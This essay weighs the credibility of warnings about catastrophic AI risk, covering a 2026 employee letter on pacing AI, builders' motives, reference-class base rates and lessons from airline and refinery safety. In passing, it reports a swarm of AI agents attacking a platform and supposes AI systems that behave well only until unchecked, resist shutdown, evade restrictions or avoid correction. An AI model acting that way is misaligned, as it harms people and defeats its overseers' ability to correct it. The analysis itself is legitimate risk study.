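In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it. akrolsmir's copy of the list, saved on the day of publication, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

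The letter was milder than the 2023 statement. Its signers wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but wrote only that the world may need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

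Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed on the need to pace the development of the most advanced models, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

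Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown a few days later but didn't say that the danger was imaginary, although people sometimes group him with LeCun for rejecting the slowdown. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also conceded part of Amodei's first concern when he said that companies should put most of their computing power into serving people, and that this was safer than racing to build systems that improve themselves.

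Zuckerberg also argued that labs have a natural incentive to make agents do what people ask, because people won't want to use ones that don't (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). This is a good argument about bounded harms, since customers can leave or sue a company whose agent deletes their files. But the incentive is weaker if a system behaves well only until it no longer has to, and liability means nothing after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to bring a case. Huang told the same September conference that companies should pause if they notice that a product isn't safe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Like LeCun, both men assume that the company will notice the problem in time.

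A count of builders on each side would be hard to interpret. The 1,134 signers worked at a handful of companies and talked to one another, so their judgments were not independent. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. Its staff were therefore probably more worried than average when they arrived. On the other hand, people who find the danger intolerable may refuse to work at an AI company, or may leave, as the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. Silence doesn't show agreement with the employer either. Some OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

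### Warnings against one's own interest

We expect companies to deny that their products are dangerous, so we learn more when one says they are. If a company that disputes nearly every warning does not dispute one, the chance that the warning is true rises from 58 to 87 percent (last column of the table). On this view, Amodei's warning should count for much more than LeCun's denial.

But this argument works only if the warning really is against the builder's interest, and Amodei's critics say it isn't. Apart from the charge that frightening warnings make a product sound powerful, their most common accusation is that Anthropic wants rules that would keep competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply with the rules he proposes, but rich, established ones could. After President Trump asked when an industry's leaders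 had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cited the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests instead that Amodei may hope to pre-empt stricter rules from government.

A public warning can also protect a company legally. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* quotes John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, on the risks that Anthropic had to disclose before selling shares to the public. He says that once the regulator has approved the disclosures, they limit the company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes.

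These motives are plausible, and together they could remove most of the warning's value as evidence. If a company would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, hearing it should change nobody's mind. But the critics haven't argued that companies are more likely to warn when a danger isn't real. Someone who distrusts Amodei completely can therefore ignore what he says, but can't treat it as evidence that AI is safe.

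The dismissals deserve the same skepticism. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would presumably buy them more slowly in a slowdown, and Meta had just released an AI agent called Muse, so Huang and Zuckerberg might well have said the same things whether or not the danger was real.

Amodei's history helps a little in judging his motives. He was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, so he can't have started in order to advertise it. But he also believed in the danger before he saw any of today's systems, so his repeating the warning after ten years adds little evidence.

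Amodei's change of mind is more informative. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time, and that this summer's events convinced him otherwise. A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic was far from the lead in 2023 and now shares it with OpenAI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, doubts that anyone else will catch up with those two companies, and a leading firm loses less from a general slowdown. Amodei says that developers would lose no commercial advantage in a coordinated one.

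The best way to check a builder's motive is to look at what the builder gives up. In September Anthropic gave up little. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was letting in outside evaluators, while any real slowing depended on others. Altman seemed to give up even less. He said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because of everything happening with safety, but Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until next year.

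By the end of November Anthropic had also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

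The delay must have cost Anthropic something, but the company also released new frontier models that same month. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading in November, rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors evidently didn't see it as much of a sacrifice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi, who thinks Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate, says that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. That seems about right. The delay is better evidence that Amodei means what he says than either of his essays, but six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that size. Even if he is sincere, his warning could turn out to be false.

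Coxon gave up his job. In the hostile opinion piece *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) objects that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. That shows Coxon wanted people to hear the warning, as one would expect of somebody who had resigned over it.

Both camps accept outside evaluation, which could make builders' motives matter less. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that Amodei and Altman have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that Zuckerberg calls independent evaluators "industry best practice". Amodei says that outside evaluators at Anthropic may publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control, and that the company may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

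Evaluators have interests too. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm with a contract that large has a reason to go easy on its client, so its reassurances should count for little unless other people can repeat its tests.

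## Choosing what to compare AI with

Even an impartial person would have to decide which past cases AI resembles. Sceptics tend to compare it with trains and coffee, while people who take the warning seriously are more likely to mention nuclear weapons or humans' role in the extinction of the mammoths. Each comparison gives a different base rate for disaster. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the *reference class problem*, which they were debating long before anyone worried about AI.

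### An Englishman in Madeira

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Judging by the figures for English people, he should stay at home, but judging by those for people with tuberculosis, he should move to Madeira. Both sets of figures are correct and he belongs to both groups, so the figures alone can't settle whether he should go.

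Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science writing in 1949, advised using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. John Smith should therefore ask what happened to English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. Without such records, Reichenbach saw no formal way to combine the two figures Smith does have, and would have told him to collect more data. The advice is sensible but soon stops helping, because narrower groups contain fewer people. The only group that fits Smith perfectly contains just him, and his outcome isn't known yet.

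Philosophers had often treated this as a difficulty for *frequentism*, the theory that an event's probability is how often such events happen. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that rival theories face it as well, including those that treat probability as a reasonable degree of belief. John Smith may not have a single true chance of getting better in Madeira. He may have one chance as an Englishman and another as a patient, just as a passenger is still relative to the train and moving relative to the track. However philosophers settle whether he has a single true chance, he has to decide which chance to act on.

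*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem" because people construct probabilities, so two models can give different numbers without either having missed a true value. That is a reasonable answer to the question about true chances, but a model's predictions are still more useful if someone has checked them. We can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10 percent chance of rain, but we can't check predictions of human extinction this way.

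Events that have never happened are especially hard to find comparisons for, because the narrowest group is empty. In 2015 Greece seemed close to leaving the euro, which no country had ever done. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who tested political experts, pointed out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. All of these had happened before, so a forecaster could start from those. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) notes that many people doubt that unique events can have probabilities, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that the answer depends on how one defines the class. Greece kept the euro, but that doesn't tell us which comparison was best, since all of them allowed for that outcome.

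### Mammoths, recalled cars and asteroids

Zach Freitas-Groff tried to do the same for AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He collected groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and worked out how often the events in each group had ended in extinction or something like it. The table gives his estimates of the chance that such an AI would cause human extinction within fifty years.

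| Group of past cases | Lowest entry | Highest entry | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Product defects | 2 in 10 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

The average for intelligent species is more than a thousand times the average for known threats. He got overall estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the groups.

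Some of that spread comes from the choice of average. An ordinary average depends mostly on the largest numbers in a list. A geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root, gives the small ones much more influence. For example, the ordinary average of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, but their geometric mean is 0.1 percent. Using the same data and weights for all his groups, Freitas-Groff got an ordinary average of 3.75 percent and a geometric mean of 0.03 percent, a more than hundredfold difference.

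The rest comes from decisions about what to count, since all these figures are based on the same extinctions. The 67 percent is the share of large-animal genera, such as mammoths, that died out soon after humans arrived. Counting species instead gives 50 percent. Freitas-Groff then asked how unusual humans are. Great apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knows no other ape has driven a species to extinction, so he divided the 50 percent by the eight living species of great ape and got 6.25 percent. Dividing it by the 450 or so species of primate gives 0.11 percent.

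Whether to divide by 450 depends on whether a superhuman AI would be more like a human or more like a typical clever ape. The warning about AI is that it would be like a human, or more so. Choosing whether to divide therefore already means rejecting or accepting most of the warning. He also looked into other human species, which a reader had suggested as a closer comparison than mammoths because they competed with our ancestors for the same resources. He thought that perhaps one of about eighteen, the Neanderthals, had died out because of us, but that the evidence was too unclear to use.

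Product defects are an odder comparison. The 58.5 percent is the share of car models recalled within fifty years of production. Only about 8 percent of models were recalled over a risk of death, and defects that could kill everyone would be much rarer still. Freitas-Groff considers this group one of the least informative and gives it little weight. He gives the most weight to the intelligent species, then to the known extinction threats.

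The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. He expects their rates to be too low as a guide to AI, because an asteroid isn't trying to kill anyone, and it is hard to kill everyone by accident. The rates could also be too high, because scientists have established that a big enough asteroid could kill everyone, but nobody has established that AI could.

These estimates cover only extinction, but a permanent loss of control would also be a one-shot catastrophe. Freitas-Groff separately estimated that a superhuman AI would come to control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources available to humanity. Not all of that would be a disaster, since people might still direct what the AI did with its share. He expects the chance of a catastrophe, including permanent loss of control, to lie between the two ranges.

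### Eighty-one inventions and no extinctions

The comparison with past inventions is closest to the argument from false alarms. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. None of them led to that outcome. The observed rate is zero, but extinction is still possible, just as a new driver can still crash after seven trips without an accident.

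Statisticians deal with this by starting from a *prior*, a spread of belief over all the possible rates, and updating it as they count. Freitas-Groff used a prior called Beta(0.5, 0.5). The two numbers in brackets work like imaginary cases added to the record, in this instance half an extinction and half a harmless invention. After *n* real inventions and no extinctions, the record contains half an extinction in *n* + 1 cases. The estimated chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction is therefore:

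0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Freitas-Groff writes the same formula as 1/(2 + 2n), where n is the number of inventions. He counts the same history in three ways, and the resulting estimates differ by up to a factor of ten. The lowest, 0.61 percent, implies a count of about 81 inventions. An estimate of 5 percent comes from 9 broad categories of invention. The highest, 6.33 percent, implies a count of about 6.9, which is presumably not a whole number because he estimated it from the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening.

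The numerator stays at 0.5 however many harmless inventions he adds, because it comes from his prior, which counts half an imaginary extinction before any data. Another analyst could have chosen a different prior, and the table shows the results with other choices.

| Belief before counting | Prior | After 7 harmless inventions | After 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, weakly held (Freitas-Groff) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.3% | 0.61% |
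| Every rate equally likely | Beta(1, 1) | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1%, weakly held | Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.13% | 0.012% |
| 1%, firmly held | Beta(1, 99) | 0.93% | 0.55% |

After seven inventions, the estimates range from 0.13 to 11 percent, although all four analysts have seen the same evidence. After eighty-one, every estimate is lower, but the analysts still disagree. The analyst who held 1 percent weakly started with an estimate one-fiftieth of Freitas-Groff's, and the ratio is the same at the end because a record with no catastrophes divides both estimates by the same factor.

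Freitas-Groff also calculated how high the true rate could be before a clean record became very surprising. With seven inventions, the rate could be as high as 49 percent and there would still be a 1 in 100 chance of seeing no extinction. With 81 it could be 5.5 percent. He says openly that the estimates depend heavily on the prior. He regards them as upper bounds, since they ignore other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years for which humans have survived. (How far our own survival biases such a count is disputed.)

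The record of harmless inventions is good evidence against a very high extinction rate. If one threatening invention in ten caused extinction, the chance of surviving 81 of them would be about 1 in 5,000. But the record gives little help in distinguishing small risks. The chance of surviving 81 inventions is about 44 percent at a rate of 1 in 100 and about 99 percent at 1 in 10,000, so a clean record favours the smaller risk by a likelihood ratio of only a little over 2. The difference between those two risks matters for deciding how much to spend on AI safety.

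### Whether AI belongs to any group at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote Tetlock's Greek example to argue that nothing similar works for AI. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they write that a forecast from past cases is accurate to the extent that the process behind the new event resembles the one behind the old events. They place coin tosses at one end of this scale, followed by car insurance, where using a different set of past accidents might change a driver's estimated risk by perhaps 20 percent. Political events such as a Greek exit are much further along. They put extinction caused by AI at the far end, as "an event like no other", although they acknowledge that it differs from the other cases only in degree.

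They consider proposed comparisons such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. In their view, none of these is evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast these with asteroid impacts, since scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use them to work out how often larger ones should occur. Scientists can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has found a comparable rule for estimating the risk from AI.

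More recent papers mostly agree that the record is limited. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says there are no precedents "or even close analogies" for the probability of an AI catastrophe. It examines how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth, rather than estimating the risk itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and that researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would unfold and what numbers to assign to each step.

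Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say we can learn nothing from the comparisons. If AI differs from earlier cases only in degree, a weak comparison should still provide weak evidence, and they accept that past catastrophes can offer qualitative insights. But they are right that it would be silly to trust a figure like 3.75 percent as much as one from an insurance table.

Anyone who accepts their argument in full has to give up the reassuring comparisons along with the alarming ones. If the mammoths are no guide to AI, then neither are coffee, trains and 81 harmless inventions, and nobody can say that the AI warning is probably false because earlier warnings were. Their remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions isn't evidence about the odds either. That leaves their argument that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release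 of AI models, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious argument about government, but it would be just as strong if the risk were 20 percent and nobody could prove it, which is a reason to be uneasy about it.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people can't avoid judging how likely things are. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has also made a forecast, just a vaguer one. She added that we already have to think about nuclear escalation, where the record consists of several close calls and one war in which a country used the bomb. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) argues similarly, in a dispute about rare disasters, that people who decide which dangers deserve an alarm are relying on probability judgments, whether or not they state them. A government that decides to wait is relying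 on such judgments too.

Hickman uses an imagined optimist and pessimist to show that numbers make a disagreement clearer. The optimist puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the pessimist puts it at 10 percent. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The optimist, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, moves up to one in a thousand, while the pessimist, who had given it 80 percent, moves up only to 10.2 percent. Hickman doesn't mention that the optimist's numbers contradict each other, which would have gone unnoticed if the optimist had only called the risk "negligible." A 1 percent chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the optimist's original figure.

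Consistent numbers can still be baseless. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that we could use anyone's track record to decide which group to believe. So Hickman has a good case for stating probabilities, but so do Narayanan and Kapoor against basing laws on one particular number.

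### Reference class tennis

Taking the *outside view* means estimating from how similar cases turned out instead of from the details of the case at hand. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than working from the details, if people use both methods with equal skill. Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it.

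Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, objects to people who announce that the outside view has settled a question and treat anyone who keeps arguing as unreasonable. He thinks ending an argument this way is justified only when the state of knowledge makes it a good idea, for example when replicated experiments have addressed the exact question. His objection fits the coffee thread, which offers a comparison as a reason not to look at AI. But it also applies to people on his own side who say that humans will be to AI as gorillas are to humans and think they have proved something.

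Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should start the conversation. Even then, two people can keep trading comparisons indefinitely, with the sceptic citing coffee and the pessimist citing mammoths. Critics call this *reference class tennis* and say it leaves people arguing from intuition, as they would have done anyway.

He finds this objection informative but not very damaging. He says some comparisons are more plausible than others, and the spread of estimates suggests what range is reasonable. He adds that listing the comparisons shows which one a person must be relying on to reach a high or low number. In his list, the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

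That last point is convincing. If a friend says the risk is 30 percent, we can guess that they think of AI as a new species and ask them why. The claim about the range is weaker, because the range depends on which groups Freitas-Groff happened to think of. Adding every failed prophecy of doom to the list would lower the bottom of the range, and removing the asteroids and the cars would raise the average. The spread is useful because it shows how much the answer depends on the comparison, but it isn't a margin of error around the true risk.

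### Looking for shared causes

A better way to choose is to ask what caused the outcomes in past cases, because those cases are relevant to AI to the extent that the same causes would be at work. This follows from what Narayanan and Kapoor say about similar processes. A doctor would have settled John Smith's problem the same way. If Madeira helps people with tuberculosis because the air is good for damaged lungs, the doctor would consider the state of Smith's lungs and ignore his nationality. The doctor would know to do this from medicine, because the two sets of figures couldn't have shown it.

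By this test, known extinction threats are a poor match. An asteroid has no builders or aims, and doesn't react to what people do about it. Product defects are a better match than they first appear, because companies under commercial pressure sometimes sell products with faults their tests missed, and AI companies might do the same. Recalls are therefore relevant to whether something will go wrong with AI, but much less relevant to how badly it would go, because an AI system, unlike a car, might resist being withdrawn.

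How well AI matches intelligent species depends on how broadly the comparison is described. Critics could say that humans wiped out other animals through hunting and disease, and that AI would do neither. Freitas-Groff answers that these are all cases of a species expanding into an environment and using it without regard to its neighbours, which a superhuman AI might also do. But he notes that the estimate may be too high because people, unlike the mammoths, design the newcomer and could test it or switch it off first.

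Coffee has almost nothing in common with AI as a cause of harm, but the sceptics' list is causally linked to the AI warning through the people who issue warnings. If fear of novelty and a hunger for attention produced the old alarms and also produce the new one, the failure of the old alarms is evidence against the new one. Mazur's count of health warnings gives some support for looking at such causes, since the source of a warning was one of his early signs of whether it was true. So a sceptic who uses the record should identify the motives behind the false alarms and show that they are also behind this one.

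We can also compare different groups with different parts of the warning about AI, so no single group has to resemble all of it. Recalls might help us understand unintended faults, and mammoths what happens when a more capable competitor goes uncorrected.

The test's obvious weakness is that people disagree about the causes. Aviation passes the test on LeCun's view that AI will become safe gradually, as aircraft did, but fails it on Yudkowsky's view that there would be no time for that. The test doesn't settle their disagreement, but it replaces an argument about whether AI is "like" an aeroplane with questions that evidence can help answer, such as whether builders' tests catch dangerous behaviour before release and whether AI systems act to avoid correction.

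Present AI systems should share more causes with future ones than anything else on Freitas-Groff's list does, because some of the same companies will probably build both, using related methods and under similar pressures. But he found them almost useless for estimating the risk of extinction. He took a database of AI incidents, fitted various curves to the number of people killed or otherwise harmed, and extrapolated to a death toll of eight billion. The data included so few deaths that none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and his estimates of the risk ranged from zero to about 1 in 10,000 a year.

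## Whether a record on small, frequent events predicts large, rare ones

Freitas-Groff extended curves from AI mishaps to eight billion deaths using data that included very few deaths, but people use the same method elsewhere with better data. Large disasters are rare, so people who want to estimate how likely one is tend to study smaller, more frequent events. Regulators count near misses, for example, and factory managers count injuries.

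The argument from past false alarms needs a similar step, called *transfer*. Builders have had plenty of practice at judging bounded harms but none at judging a one-shot catastrophe, so their record is relevant to a catastrophe only if their success carries over. Nobody can test this directly for human extinction. But researchers have studied whether small events predict large ones for air crashes, refinery explosions and asteroids, and whether people who forecast everyday events well can also forecast rare ones. Their answers differ a lot.

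### Airlines with more accidents and fewer deaths

In 1996 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator, compared the country's major airlines by their accidents and incidents, without saying which accidents were fatal. The argument for this method is that luck helps determine whether a mishap becomes a fatal crash. Fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can greatly change an airline's record, so counting mishaps as well gives a larger and more stable sample.

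In *Up Where We Belong?* (1997), Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, checked whether the mishaps were related to the deaths, using the same period as the regulator, January 1990 to March 1996. He measured an airline's death risk as the chance that a passenger who picks one of its flights at random will die on it. To calculate this, he added up the fraction of people killed in each crash and divided by the airline's total number of flights. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2.

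He then calculated the *correlation* between airlines' death risk and their rates of lesser events. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that airlines with more lesser events also have a higher death risk, a value near zero means there is almost no relation, and a negative value means that airlines with more lesser events tend to have a lower death risk.

| Events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
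|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

American investigators define an accident as an event that involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The "serious" group excludes turbulence accidents, accidents at the gate and other minor ones. Barnett pointed out that accidents became a worse guide to fatal crashes as he removed the minor ones, even though the serious accidents that remained resemble fatal crashes most.

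These correlations don't show that passengers should prefer airlines with more accidents. Barnett and Alexander Wang also published them in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), with figures that show how few deaths they are based on. Between 1987 and 1996, the airlines that had national networks before deregulation made 44.7 million domestic flights, and passengers died in 15 accidents. Those accidents add up to only 6.63 full losses, more than half of them at USAir and none at American or TWA. The correlations presumably depend on even fewer crashes, because they cover only a little over six of the ten years. They also compare only a handful of airlines. If there were ten, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.34 about one time in three.

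Barnett and Wang also doubted that the airlines differed in safety. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the other national airlines, but even if all of them had been equally safe, there was an 11 percent chance that the unluckiest would have had as large a share of the losses as USAir. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. After 1996 it had no passenger deaths for at least three years, while American, which had a perfect domestic record in the earlier figures, had a fatal accident.

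If the airlines were about equally safe, the differences in their death rates were mostly luck, and nothing could have predicted them. So the table shows that a regulator could not have used minor accidents to identify the most dangerous airline, but it doesn't show whether minor accidents reveal anything about an airline's underlying risk.

The trend over time is better evidence. Barnett (2007) wrote in *Measure for Measure* that accidents on American domestic jets more than doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while accidents that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight. Anyone who judged safety by counting accidents would have thought flying was becoming more dangerous. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but that is also a reason not to rely on the count.

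Barnett also compared yearly measures of safety from 1987 to 2006. The correlation with death risk was −0.18 for the rate of all accidents per departure, 0.41 for fatal accidents and 0.56 for aircraft destroyed. Fatal accidents were bound to have some connection with death risk, since the deaths occur in them, but they were still only a moderate guide to it. A crash that kills one of 300 passengers counts as one fatal accident, the same as a crash that kills all 300.

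Part of the explanation is that an accident without deaths can be a sign of strength. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and the pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba. The landing damaged the aircraft and caused minor injuries. Official statistics class this as an accident, like a crash that kills everyone, but Barnett says many people found it more reassuring than horrifying. The crew had coped with a serious fuel mistake.

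The record of aviation, LeCun's favourite comparison for AI, is a problem for both sides of the argument. American accidents doubled while flying got much safer, so a growing list of small failures is weak evidence of a coming disaster. That includes the everyday AI failures, such as invented legal citations, that people who worry about AI sometimes collect as signs of worse to come. By the same reasoning, a builder whose products rarely fail in small ways hasn't shown that they won't fail in a large one. Airline safety can be checked directly by counting deaths, as Barnett did over tens of millions of flights, but nobody can do that for a one-shot catastrophe.

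### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, after the federal agency that investigates such accidents urged it to.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, separated two kinds of hazard. Personal safety hazards, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards, such as leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and failed alarms, can lead to an explosion that kills people throughout the plant and outside it. BP had worked hard on personal safety and greatly improved its injury rates. It also used those rates as its main measure of process safety, and its managers took the improvement to mean that the risk of a major accident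 was under control. The Panel said this had created a "false sense of confidence". Other companies measured process safety the same way.

BP was right to take its falling injury rate as evidence about slips and falls, but the handrails and careful driving that lower that rate do nothing about a corroded pipe. An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake by judging safety from how often its chatbot gives wrong answers or offends a customer. These errors happen every day, so they are easy to count and reduce, but reducing them might have little to do with whether a more capable system would resist being switched off.

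BP had some better information. Its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, had process accidents in 2000, and Texas City had two other fatal accidents in 2004. The company also collected some figures on process safety, but apparently didn't understand or accept what they implied. The Panel thought workers were probably under-reporting near misses. Staff combined the figures as reports moved up the company, so nobody at the top of the refining business could see how an individual refinery was doing.

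The Panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and found serious weaknesses at every one, including a tolerance for dangerous departures from safe practice. Only Texas City had suffered a disaster on that scale. Managers at the other four could have felt safe because of their records, so the Panel warned that "people can forget to be afraid" and that time without a process accident doesn't necessarily mean that all is well.

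The Panel examined only one company, and did so because a disaster had happened there. It was asked to review BP's safety management, and it didn't test statistically whether refineries with fewer injuries have fewer explosions. So Texas City shows that a company's injury record can improve while a serious risk of disaster remains, but not that the two are unrelated.

Many safety managers have believed that small, frequent events and large, rare ones are closely related, because of Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Managers often took it to mean that reducing the less serious accidents would reduce major injuries too.

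Critics have objected that nobody can check Heinrich's original files, and that a ratio between large and small accidents doesn't show that they have the same causes. Heinrich was describing accidents of a similar kind. If hundreds of people trip on the same loose stair, most will be unhurt, some will be bruised and one may break a hip. Fixing the stair would prevent all of these accidents, so the triangle works well here. It fails when a manager adds up every sort of accident in a refinery and assumes that an explosion belongs at the top of the same triangle as trips on a stair.

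Still, there are reasons to expect some link, since a company that neglects minor hazards may also neglect major ones. *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) found one across American chemical facilities. The researchers matched the injuries and illnesses on record with the workplace safety regulator for 1996 to 2000 against the accident histories that the environmental regulator had collected for the same years. One of them, Isadore Rosenthal, also sat on the Baker Panel. The study doesn't contradict the panel, because a real link can still give a manager very little reassurance.

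Suppose there are 1,000 chemical plants, and 100 of them are badly run. Over ten years, a badly run plant has a 1 in 100 chance of a major accident and a well-run one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Suppose also that 60 percent of the well-run plants have low injury rates, but only 20 percent of the badly run ones do. Then plants with high injury rates have about twice as many major accidents per plant as those with low rates, 2.6 per thousand plants compared with 1.3. A researcher with data on enough plants would correctly find that injury rates and major accidents are linked. But the manager of a plant with a low injury rate learns only that its risk is about 1.3 in 1,000 instead of the average of 1.9. And 20 of the plants with low injury rates are badly run, with a risk of 1 in 100.

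The Baker Panel told BP to develop indicators specific to process safety, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also called for new ones. Before the explosion, BP had already started to pay more attention to overdue inspections and leaks. Small leaks predict explosions much better than sprained ankles do, because explosions often start with leaks. An AI builder could similarly record every time a system got around a restriction. A low count would then be relevant to the risk of losing control, provided that the builder's tests would have caught such behaviour.

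### Why it works for asteroids

Large asteroid impacts are also rare, and nobody has witnessed one that threatened civilisation, so scientists estimate how often they happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Over a wide range, impacts become rarer by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase in energy, so scientists can extend the pattern to energies they have never seen. To use invented numbers, suppose impacts of a certain small energy happen about once a year, and impacts with ten times the energy are eight times rarer. An impact with a million times the energy is six of these steps away, so we should expect one about every 262,000 years (six eights multiplied together).

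Even here, a small error compounds with each step. If each step made impacts six times rarer instead of eight, the answer would be one every 47,000 years, and if it made them ten times rarer, one every million years. Thousands of observations are so useful because they fix the slope of the line. Astronomers can also check the result by counting craters and looking for large asteroids with telescopes.

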